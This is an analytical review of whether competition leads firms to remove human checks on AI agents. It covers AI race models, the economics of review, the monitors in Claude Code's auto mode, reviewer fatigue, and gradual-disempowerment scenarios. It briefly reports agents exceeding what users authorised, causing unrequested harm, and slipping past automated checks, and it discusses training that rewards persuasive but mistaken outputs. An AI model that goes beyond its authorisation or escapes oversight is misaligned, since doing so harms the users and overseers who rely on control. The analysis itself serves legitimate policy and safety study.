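The calculation shows only that restraint is possible. If each owner expects the other to push every year, both are right to push every year. Dockner and Löffler reach a more hopeful result in *Rivalry Restraint as Equilibrium Behavior*. In their model, managers choose production rates over time, owners set the managers' incentives, and restraint emerges from the owners' own interests. In either case, the same firms have to stay in business and keep responding to each other, because nobody can punish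 a rival that has already won for good.

### Races with a single winner

A technology race may end that way. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

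A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams with maximum enmity. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Suppose both have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one considers cutting it slightly. This raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut, and winning is worth *s* to it, so its expected gain is *s* times the cut. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, so its expected loss is half the cut. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is one half, so both teams settle on half the possible safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

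Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, because it wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases. If both chose full safety, each would expect 0.5. But a team that chose full safety alone would win only one time in eight and expect 0.125. The structure is the same as in the quantity example, but the penalty for holding back alone is much heavier.

With five teams instead of two, the equilibrium level of safety falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If two teams care half as much about losing to each other, both choose full safety. A wider range of capability also increases safety, because cutting corners does little to change the chance of winning for a team that is far ahead or far behind.

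In the model, knowing more about capability can make the race more dangerous. When two teams again have maximum enmity but capability now ranges from 0 to 2, both choose full safety if they know nothing about anyone's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If each knows both teams' capabilities, the chance is about 42%, because teams that find they are nearly equal cut safety to get ahead.

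In this model, the AI is the prize rather than an agent acting for someone, and once a team has built it, it either works or causes a disaster. The model therefore applies to developers that hold back the AI they build. A firm that deploys agents and has people check their work is in this kind of race only if one competitor can win its whole market at once.

A rule that the highest score always wins is severe, even for developers. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model to two states competing for a dangerous technology and lets luck affect who wins. A number, *m*, sets how decisive a lead is. If one side's score is half a point behind because it has been more careful, it still wins about 38% of the time when *m* is 1, but less than 1% of the time when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.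 When luck matters a lot, public information also becomes safer than private information, because states that discover a large gap between them compete less. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about knowledge therefore depends partly on their assumption that even a small lead guarantees a win.

The temptation to cut corners also depends on a side's position in the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that gain knowledge over time and can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The state most tempted to cut corners can be one that is somewhat behind but still able to win, if it is hostile enough to the leader. The paper compares it to a runner near the end of a race who can win only by cheating, whereas a runner far behind gives up. Making the technology safer does not always help, because states may respond by using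 more powerful and riskier versions of it.

People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that participants responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't respond this way because they choose their safety level only once.

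### When a disaster would ruin both sides

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Once the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

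The outcome depends on the size of the risk. In one of the paper's settings, safety advances at half of full speed, and a firm's own progress affects its profit twice as strongly as its rival's progress does. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace for ever. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria. Above 1, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always raced, so a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

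At low risk, both firms make more if they both race than if they both slow down, so an agreement between them would not help. The firms count only their own lost profits, and the model leaves out losses to others, which may be far larger. Competition explains racing more fully in the middle range of risk, where both firms would prefer to slow down but neither wants to do so alone. In an example with a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Trying restraint and failing lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, far less than in *Racing to the Precipice*, because the leader can speed up again.

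Knowing that a rival is close gives teams a reason to cut safety when they choose only once, but when they can respond over time, seeing what a rival is doing also lets them react if it breaks from a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new models stay hidden until they are deployed. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, so at intermediate risk the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough.

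This model has no AI agents acting for a firm either. It reduces each developer's technology to a single level of capability and assumes that better models do not speed up research on their successors. If they did, a short burst of racing might create a lead the rival could not close, and the penalty for slowing down could be much larger than 1.5%.

A disaster may also be worse than losing. Armstrong and colleagues allow for this only up to a point, since in their model a rival's success can be as bad as a disaster but never worse. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the harm from a disaster exceed everything a state could gain by winning. They consider two states that can either pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or race towards it with a 15% risk of disaster. If the states think a disaster would be bad enough,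 both pause out of self-interest. If they fear each other's victory more, both race. In some cases between these two, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

In other cases, the leading state pauses while the weaker one races. The leader knows that its rival may overtake it, but it already has a good chance of winning and is more afraid of a catastrophe. Its restraint gives the rival an opportunity, as the argument about competition predicts, but the leader judges that racing would leave it worse off.

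## How much does a firm lose by having people check its AI agents?

A firm that deploys AI agents can use its own records to work out much of what it loses by having people review their work. It pays for the reviewers' time, and finished work is delayed while it waits for review, but the reviewers catch some mistakes.

### Delay and throughput

Suppose a task takes one person 8 hours to do and a colleague 2 hours to review. A firm that reviews its work takes 10 hours, 25% longer than a firm that doesn't. Now both firms buy agents that do the work in 0.8 hours, but review still takes a person 2 hours. The firm with review finishes in 2.8 hours, which is more than three times as fast as before but three and a half times as long as its competitor takes.

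The gap is still two hours, though, as it was when people did the work. Customers who want a contract by tomorrow morning won't notice the difference, but it will be the main concern for those who hire whoever answers first.

Delays add up when tasks depend on each other. If a project consists of 20 such tasks, a firm that must approve each one before starting the next takes 56 hours, while its competitor without review takes 16. If the tasks are independent, a firm with enough agents and reviewers can still finish all 20 in 2.8 hours.

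Review also limits throughput, the number of tasks a firm completes in a day. An agent that needs 0.8 hours per task produces ten in an eight-hour day, but one reviewer can check only four, so the backlog grows by six tasks a day. After ten working days, the reviewer is 60 tasks behind, which is 15 days of reading. Two more reviewers would solve this, since three people can check twelve tasks a day. But each task would still take 2.8 hours, 0.8 for the agent and 2 for the review. Splitting each review among several people would shorten that, but then none of them would have read the whole thing.

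Reviewers also need some slack. Suppose a reviewer can check an average of four tasks a day, and tasks arrive at random, averaging three a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to approval is 1/(4 − 3), or one working day, of which only 2 hours is reading. If arrivals rise by 20%, to 3.6 a day, the average rises to 1/(4 − 3.6), or two and a half days, even though the reviewer can still just about keep up. A second reviewer who takes tasks from the same queue would cut that to about 2.5 hours. Hiring more reviewers could nearly eliminate the wait, but the reading would still take an average of 2 hours per task.

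If an agent has to ask permission while it works, the delay can be much longer than the time it takes to read the request. The coding agent Claude Code originally asked before changing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that, as a result, users could not start a large task and walk away. A request may take five seconds to read, but if the agent asks just after its user has gone home at six, the job stops until nine the next morning.

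### When a check pays for itself

Checking slows a firm down but can still save it money overall if reviewers prevent expensive mistakes. Let *c* be the cost of one check, including the reviewer's pay and the firm's losses from the delay. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, and *q* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Let *L* be the firm's average saving from catching an error, after paying to fix it. One check then saves *p* × *q* × *L* on average, so it pays for itself when *L* is greater than *c*/(*p* × *q*).

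A check might cost $15, which covers 12 minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour plus $3 for the delay. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 1.6% of checks prevent an error. Checking then saves money when an average error costs the firm more than about $940 ($15 ÷ 0.016). If only 0.2% of outputs are wrong, an average error has to cost more than about $9,400.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Break-even cost of an error if 2% of outputs are wrong | Break-even cost if 0.2% are wrong |
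|---|---|---|
| 80% | $940 | $9,400 |
| 40% | $1,900 | $19,000 |
| 10% | $7,500 | $75,000 |

More reliable agents therefore make review harder to justify, even if the reviewers are as good as ever. But firms tend to give reliable agents more serious work. If a firm moves its agents from meeting notes to bank transfers, the error rate may fall tenfold while the loss from each error rises tenfold, leaving the case for review as strong as before.

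The length of a review matters as much as its accuracy. The two-hour review in the earlier example would cost $120 in pay alone, which raises the break-even figure to $7,500 when 2% of outputs are wrong. So it rarely makes sense for a firm to check all its agents' work in the same way. Osmani suggests glancing at a change to a configuration file and running a full set of checks on anything that handles payments.

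The formula also assumes that reviewers never damage good work. Suppose they reject or worsen 5% of the correct outputs, and each of these mistakes costs the firm $50. That adds $2.45 to the average cost of a check and raises the break-even from about $940 to about $1,090. The adjustment is small here, but it would grow quickly if reviewers often interfered with work better than their own.

A firm may drop review because it has calculated that the savings outweigh any loss in quality. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect people to sometimes use agents whose decisions are no better than their own, or even worse, as long as the agents save enough cost and effort. Where mistakes cost little, that is a reasonable choice, and a competitor who checks everything is wasting money.

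### Losses the firm leaves out

The break-even calculation uses the firm's own losses, which can be much smaller than the total. Suppose an average error does $10,000 of damage, of which $9,500 falls on people outside the firm. If 2% of outputs are wrong and checking catches 80% of errors, a $15 check prevents $160 of damage on average. The firm would bear only $8 of that damage, so it saves $7 per output by not checking, while outsiders lose $152.

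Estimates of the cost of errors miss rare disasters for a different reason. Suppose one output in a million causes a loss of $50 million, an average of $50 per output. A reviewer who would catch 80% of such disasters saves an average of $40 per check, well over the $15 each check costs. But a firm that produces 10,000 outputs a year can expect only one disaster a century. There is about a 95% chance that its records for the last five years contain none, in which case a manager who estimates the cost of errors from those records will leave out the largest cost.

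Even a manager who knew the true risk might ignore most of it. If the firm is worth $5 million, its owners can lose no more than that in a disaster, because bankruptcy leaves the other $45 million of losses to creditors, customers and strangers. The disaster then costs the owners an average of only $5 per output. A check saves them $4 of that, which is less than the check costs, so they would be better off financially if they stopped checking.

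Courts, regulators and contracts with customers can make the firm bear some of these losses. Without them, a firm can gain by dropping human review even when others lose more than it gains.

### What software firms have measured

Software teams keep unusually good records of review. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits the change, a colleague normally reads it, and someone then merges it into the main version. The team's tools log the time of each step.

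Most of the published figures come from companies that sell software to development teams. One of them, Faros AI, followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as the teams went from low to high use of AI. According to Osmani, who collected its figures, the median review time rose by 441.5%, to more than five times what it had been. The number of changes that teams merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

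Osmani thinks nobody decided to stop reviewing. Reviewers could not keep pace, so teams merged code unread and got used to it. Teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better than the rest. The queueing example would lead us to expect this, since a modest overload is enough to cause very long delays. Faros also found that changes had grown 51% larger on average, so each took longer to read. And agents usually discard their reasoning when they deliver the code, so the reviewer has to work out what a change was for.

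Some of the code delayed by the rise in review time may not have been worth much. GitClear, another vendor in Osmani's survey, found that people who used AI every day produced about four times as much code as people who didn't. But compared with their own output a year earlier, their real productivity was up by only about 12%, and GitClear's Bill Harding says some of that gain reflects stronger developers choosing to use AI. A firm that uses the amount of code in the queue to measure what it loses to human review will therefore greatly overestimate the loss.

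Reviewers also had plenty to catch. CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, compared 320 changes people had written with AI and 150 they had written alone. It found about 1.7 times as many problems in the changes written with AI. Faros reported that incidents per merged change rose by 242.7%. Both companies profit when managers worry about code quality, and neither comparison shows that AI caused the whole difference. Still, the figures give no reason to think that software firms had reached error rates so low that review was no longer worth its cost.

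Anthropic has published the closest thing to a direct measurement of what a firm gains by removing human checks. In 2026 it gave Claude Code an "auto mode", in which a second AI system approves or blocks each action in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, its users merged about 25% more changes.

That is a real advantage, but it is much smaller than the three-and-a-half-fold difference in the example above, probably in part because these firms stopped approving individual actions but still reviewed the finished work. Adobe, for instance, uses auto mode to build pricing and promotional pages, and its engineers then review the completed changes. The 25% figure may overstate the benefit, because the most productive teams may have adopted auto mode first, and counting merged changes has the same weakness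 as counting lines of code. Anthropic also sells the product and has an interest in long, uninterrupted sessions.

A firm can keep human review and still get large gains from AI agents, at least on some projects. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (2026) reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later, and that human developers review the code. Engineers working with agents completed one complex migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

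In October 2026 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated but humans remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), a Decrypt news article on Google DeepMind's findings, reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

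Steering an agent includes telling it what to do next, which somebody would have to do even in a firm with no checks, so the 88% figure does not mean that 88% of changes failed review. Dropping the final check would therefore not have removed the human from most of Google DeepMind's changes. In the worked example, the firm without review has agents that can do the whole task alone, but by this measure such tasks were still a minority.

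### How often people refuse

Users gain little from the time they spend on approvals if they approve almost everything. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%.

Careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate, since most commands are harmless. But the rate is suspicious because the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval before it starts work. Even if they reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it contains a mistake, they have evidently read it. A plan requires one fairly interesting decision, whereas permission requests can come by the dozen while the user is concentrating on something else.

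Many users have stopped answering agents' permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all such requests turned off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved certain commands. Many of these rules, such as permission to run any Python program, were so broad that they effectively let the agent do anything.

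Experience seems to make people more willing to let an agent act without approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study by Anthropic, found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had apparently stopped approving actions in advance and started watching for trouble. Watching takes much less time than reviewing each action, but it gives less protection against an action that nobody can undo.

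The same study concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. If so, some firms are paying for more restraint than they need. But a model that can finish a long task may still make a rare and expensive mistake along the way, and the break-even calculation depends on such mistakes.

Many users did stop restraining their agents, as the argument about competition predicts, but competition doesn't seem to have been the reason. The permission requests were tedious and could be turned off in a moment. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely, and the company adopted auto mode to prevent that. Individual engineers can remove a firm's restraints before the firm has lost any customers to a rival.

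### Do the checks catch mistakes?

Anthropic tested the permission requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

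If a check catches only 13.6% of errors, as the testers' checks did, instead of 80%, a $15 check pays for itself only when the average error costs more than about $5,500, up from $940. The testers' checks were much cheaper than $15, though. If each click takes 10 cents of somebody's time and one command in 10,000 is dangerous, checking pays for itself when a dangerous command does more than about $7,400 of damage. Deleting a company's production database could easily do that much, so even a poor check may be worth having if there is nothing better.

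Human checking adds very little when a firm already has a better automated check. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the automated check had let through, so a firm that used both would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the automated check alone.

The experiment probably understates how well people check agents at work. The testers were in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. An engineer responsible for a bank's payment system would presumably read more carefully. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, and an AI model graded the harm.

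The software did worse in Anthropic's earlier test of auto mode, which used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. The automated check missed 17% of them. Some of these cases were included only because an employee had refused the action at the time, so attentive people do catch some overreach. Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

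Permission requests test whether people notice danger. A firm also wants to know whether people improve the finished work, and the best evidence on that comes from an experiment outside programming. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some had no AI, and the rest had one of thirteen language models of varying strength. Experts marked the results out of 7. For the tasks that involved only analysis and writing, they also marked answers the models had produced alone.

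People working alone averaged 3.52 on these tasks, and people with a model averaged 4.34. The models' own answers improved steadily with training computation, from about 3.3 to 3.7 for the weakest models to about 5 to 6 for the strongest. But the work people handed in stayed at around 4.3, with no detectable difference between weak and strong models. People added more than half a point to what a weak model could do alone, but took about a point or more off what a strong one could do.

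Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they could write themselves, and that they make a very good draft worse, bringing it closer to their own standard. Laziness does not fully explain this, because a mark of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay. Participants with one of the best models could often have earned the bonus by submitting its answer without editing it.

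These results do not apply directly to human review. The participants wrote their own prompts, so some of the lost quality may have come from poor prompts rather than poor edits. The tasks took 20 to 60 minutes, and the models could only chat, with hardly any of the tools that agents now use. Participants could also rewrite the model's answers freely, whereas a reviewer who can only accept a draft or send it back has much less opportunity to make it worse.

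Human editing might lower the average quality of reports and still protect a firm from serious mistakes. A consultant might make a good report slightly worse throughout but notice that it recommends the wrong supplier. That could be acceptable to a firm whose main worry is an occasional $50,000 error. But if a firm sells polished reports, Merali's experiment is a reason to have people approve its best models' work without editing it.

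### What reviewing does to the reviewer

Even a good reviewer may get worse over a long session. In the experiment with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the harm outlasts the fatigue of checking. They take the idea from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets. The operator then steps in only when something unusual happens, which is when practice matters most.

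In a software firm, this means an engineer who reviews agents' code all day gradually loses the ability to write it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct because it passed its tests. Experts also rely too heavily on AI for work just outside their own field, such as writing code in an unfamiliar programming language.

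Training could make this worse, because developers often train and evaluate models on users' reactions, including whether users approve the output. Tired reviewers are more likely to approve an explanation because it is fluent and confident. If training rewards such explanations, the next model's mistakes will be harder to spot, and reviewers will approve more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not claim to have measured it.

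Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. They argue that authorising an agent's actions means following a plan with many steps while it is in progress, which is much harder than judging a web page. They also think that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs would help, but not that they would solve the problem. They point out that users rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that a persuasive one can lead a reviewer to settle on an opinion too early.

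The evidence is stronger for short-term fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. The testers' performance fell within a single session, and a break might have restored it. Much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from other activities, such as an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, or from developers' own accounts of how dull their work has become. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper based on other people's research, and it does not measure how reviewers of AI agents change over months or years.

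If skills do fade, a firm can easily misjudge what review is worth. Suppose it tests its reviewers just after they stop doing the work themselves and finds that they catch 80% of errors. Two years later they may catch only 40%, which would double the break-even cost of an error from about $940 to about $1,900. The firm would keep paying for checks that were no longer worth the money unless it retested the reviewers by planting known errors in the agents' work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

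## Do firms with less human checking win?

A firm that pays for human checks it doesn't need can survive for years if its rivals pay for them too. Several writers on AI risk argue that once agents are good enough, some firm will stop checking and do better, and its rivals will have to copy it or close. Their critics expect that firm to have an expensive accident. Neither side has much direct evidence about AI agents, but stock exchanges, trading firms and makers of driverless cars have all taken people out of their operations, so there is some experience to compare with the predictions.

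### The case that competition pushes people out

An early version of the argument appears in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano expected machine learning to make people much better at achieving what they can measure, such as higher profits or lower reported crime, than what they actually want. People would patch the worst problems for a while, until the systems became too complicated for anyone to follow. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano was describing how a catastrophe would happen if there were one, and in 2019 he thought people would probably avoid it.

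Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells a similar story about companies. Software firms start selling an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't hand their decisions to it begin to fall behind, so nearly all companies hand them over. The most automated companies close deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another, until waiting for a human-run bank becomes a waste of time. By the time people realise these companies no longer serve them, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them.

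Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, companies replace engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up, while countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance. He concludes that correcting one company or AI system would not be enough, because the pressure to produce would push another into its place.

The fullest version is by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. For the economy, their argument runs roughly as follows.

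1. Economies serve people fairly well, partly because people choose what to buy and where to work, and partly because production needs human labour.
2. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most of that labour. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train.
3. Firms hand over decisions as well as tasks. Those that insist on strict human oversight fall behind and may fail.
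4. People lose their wages, and with them most of their power to strike, boycott or spend.
5. Firms that have gained from the change use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse.

Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so the fourth step would be an enormous change. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even while growing richer, if they kept some income from shares or government payments but machines made most of the economic decisions.

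Human review matters mainly at the third step. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labour will be too fast, large-scale and complex for people to oversee, and that AI systems will eventually make better decisions about investment and supply. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that machines will soon replace, which would leave fewer people able to check the machines. These are reasons to expect review to become expensive, but they don't measure what happens to firms that keep it.

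The larger conclusion could hold even if the claim about review is wrong. A company might keep human review by employing five people to approve its agents' decisions, while all its other workers lost their wages. Conversely, a company whose agents reliably did what its owners wanted could drop review without the owners losing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI continuing to improve, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies in all scenarios of this kind.

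Business writers make the third step sound more immediate. In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Cheek predicts that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep people in the loop "for decisions that a machine could have made yesterday". His example is a car that brakes before its driver has noticed the danger. He applies the argument to price changes, delivery routes and customer queries, but exempts decisions where a mistake could do serious harm. He also admits that there is a "reliability tax", because a firm may at first spend longer auditing an agent's output than it would have spent on the work. He thinks the winners accept this extra work until they can trust the agent.

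In 2025 the consulting firm BCG imagined an insurer with no employees that charges half the usual premium and settles claims in minutes. No such insurer existed at the time. BCG thought customers might doubt that it would honour its policies, and that it might need an established company to guarantee them. If so, it would have to pay for some of the trust that its rivals already had.

### Why careless firms might lose

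In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect market forces to keep people in control. They write that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and watching them do it, much as factory workers now monitor machines that replaced manual labour.

They accept that companies have often raced to cut corners on safety, including in American steamboats, mines and meatpacking. They argue that these races happened because other people bore the cost of accidents, and ended when regulation made the companies bear it. Inspections, liability rules and safety labels can each do this. They exclude military AI from the argument.

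Narayanan and Kapoor, however, agree with the pessimists about the strictest form of human review, in which a person must approve every action. They expect that person to become a rubber stamp or the firm to lose to a less safe competitor. They favor audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, and automatic limits on what a system can do. The two camps therefore agree that firms can't review every action and stay competitive, but disagree about whether firms can stay competitive while keeping any effective control.

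Some economists have a different reason for optimism. Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's story requires AI agents to extract huge "agency rents", the extra that an agent can keep for itself because its principal can't watch it closely. He thought economic research on principals and agents gave strong evidence against rents that large.

Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined his objection in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and found that competition could limit what AI agents extract from their principals. A principal who can choose among several otherwise identical agents can use an auction to pick the one that would extract the least, and AI agents are much easier to copy than skilled workers. On this view, competition tempts a firm to stop checking but also gives it better-behaved agents to choose from.

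Christiano replied that the rents need not be large. If many agents each kept an ordinary amount, AI systems as a group would grow rich, and people's share of influence over the future would shrink even if their wealth grew. Economic models of principals and agents also fit AI poorly. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two. Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent will do something harmful that nobody had thought of.

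In practice, the auction also depends on checking, because a firm can choose the best-behaved agent only if somebody has checked the agents' work. If every supplier builds on the same flawed model, switching suppliers won't help.

The pessimists' best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that customers and regulators can punish only the failures they can see and trace. A car crash is easy to see and to trace to a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media is different, because it is hard to prove what a recommendation system did to its users, and that neither the market nor regulators dealt with it well. A firm whose agents slightly mislead thousands of customers looks more like a social media company than a carmaker.

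Their best reply is that the damage happens slowly enough for regulators to act. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, even where no law prevented it. This reply is now weaker for software. paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, reports that coding agents triggered more than half of the roughly six million daily deployments at Vercel, a company that hosts websites, in June 2026, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these deployments were only previews, so the figure is better evidence of who starts changes than of who runs important systems. Even so, a regulator who needs several years to write a rule is poorly placed to respond to a change this fast.

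### The floor of the New York Stock Exchange

For most of the twentieth century, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange handled its trades. Each stock had a specialist, who matched buyers with sellers and sometimes traded with his own firm's money to keep the price steady. By the early 2000s, electronic markets could match the same orders almost instantly.

American rules helped the floor keep its business. If the floor had the best price for a share, other markets were not supposed to trade at a worse one, even though the floor took time to answer and the price might have gone by then. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, adopted Regulation NMS, which protected a price only if a computer could trade at it immediately. Other markets could then ignore a price that a person still had to confirm. The rules took full effect in 2007.

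According to the SEC's 2010 review of the stock market, the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009. Its average time to complete a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds over the same period.

It is hard to tell how much business the New York Stock Exchange lost because its human trading process was slower than its rivals' automatic ones. Between October 2006 and January 2007 it introduced the Hybrid Market, which let computers execute most orders without a specialist, and it kept losing business after it had become fast. New electronic markets were also competing on fees, and brokers were matching more orders privately. Regulators had first protected the floor from competition and then removed that protection, which makes the effect of slowness even harder to isolate.

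Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, Speed, and Stock Market Quality*, studied how the Hybrid Market affected trading. It cut the time to execute an order at the market price from ten seconds to less than one. Prices became more accurate, meaning they contained less random noise. But the gap between buying and selling prices widened, so it cost more to trade immediately. They attribute this to adverse selection, the risk that whoever accepts a posted price knows something that the person who posted it does not. When that risk rises, traders who post prices widen the gap to protect themselves.

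So some investors had got a better deal from the slower market, but the exchange automated anyway. It has never removed people entirely. When it closed the floor in March 2020 because of Covid-19, trading continued electronically. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Rösch found in *Does Floor Trading Matter?* that the market worked less well without the floor traders.

A specialist, however, did the work himself rather than reviewing a computer's decisions. The closest modern equivalent is an AI agent that has to ask permission for each purchase while the price is moving. A ten-second delay is harmful in share trading because a price can be out of date in less time than that, so the floor's decline is weak evidence about agents whose work can wait.

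### Knight Capital's missing check

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares, and its computers sent trading orders without a person approving each one. On 1 August 2012, the computers lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC described the causes in an order the following year.

In the last days of July, Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no second technician review the installation. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran the old function. The eighth kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. While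 trying to fill 212 of them, it made over four million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff tried to fix the error by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. Investors rescued the company within a week with $400 million, and the trading firm Getco merged with it in 2013.

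No person could have approved four million trades in 45 minutes, and a firm that required such approval could not have stayed in the trading business. But a second technician could have compared the eight servers before any of them went into use, which would have taken a little working time without slowing any trades. Knight's loss is therefore evidence for reviewing changes to the software, but it gives very little support for reviewing each action the software takes.

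Most of the loss fell on Knight and its shareholders, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict for a careless firm. Its competitors did not go back to having humans approve trades afterward, and the SEC did not ask them to. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that required brokers to have controls that would automatically block erroneous orders. Knight is famous because it failed. Other trading firms may have skipped the same check for years and made money without anyone reporting on it.

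### Waymo, Cruise and the person in the car

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from driverless cars. They compare four companies: Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and has a reputation for caution; Cruise, which belonged to General Motors and expanded more aggressively; Tesla, whose critics accuse it of testing on its own customers; and Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. By April 2025, Waymo was ahead, Cruise was shutting down and Uber had sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause this outcome.

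Cruise's taxis had crashed before the company's famous accident. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* attributes a crash in June 2022 to faulty software, which made a Cruise taxi stop suddenly during a left turn. In August 2023 regulators let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. Days later, a Cruise taxi and an emergency vehicle collided, according to *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*.

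On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and state officials said the company had not shown them the full video at first. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, and moved what remained into its driver-assistance work.

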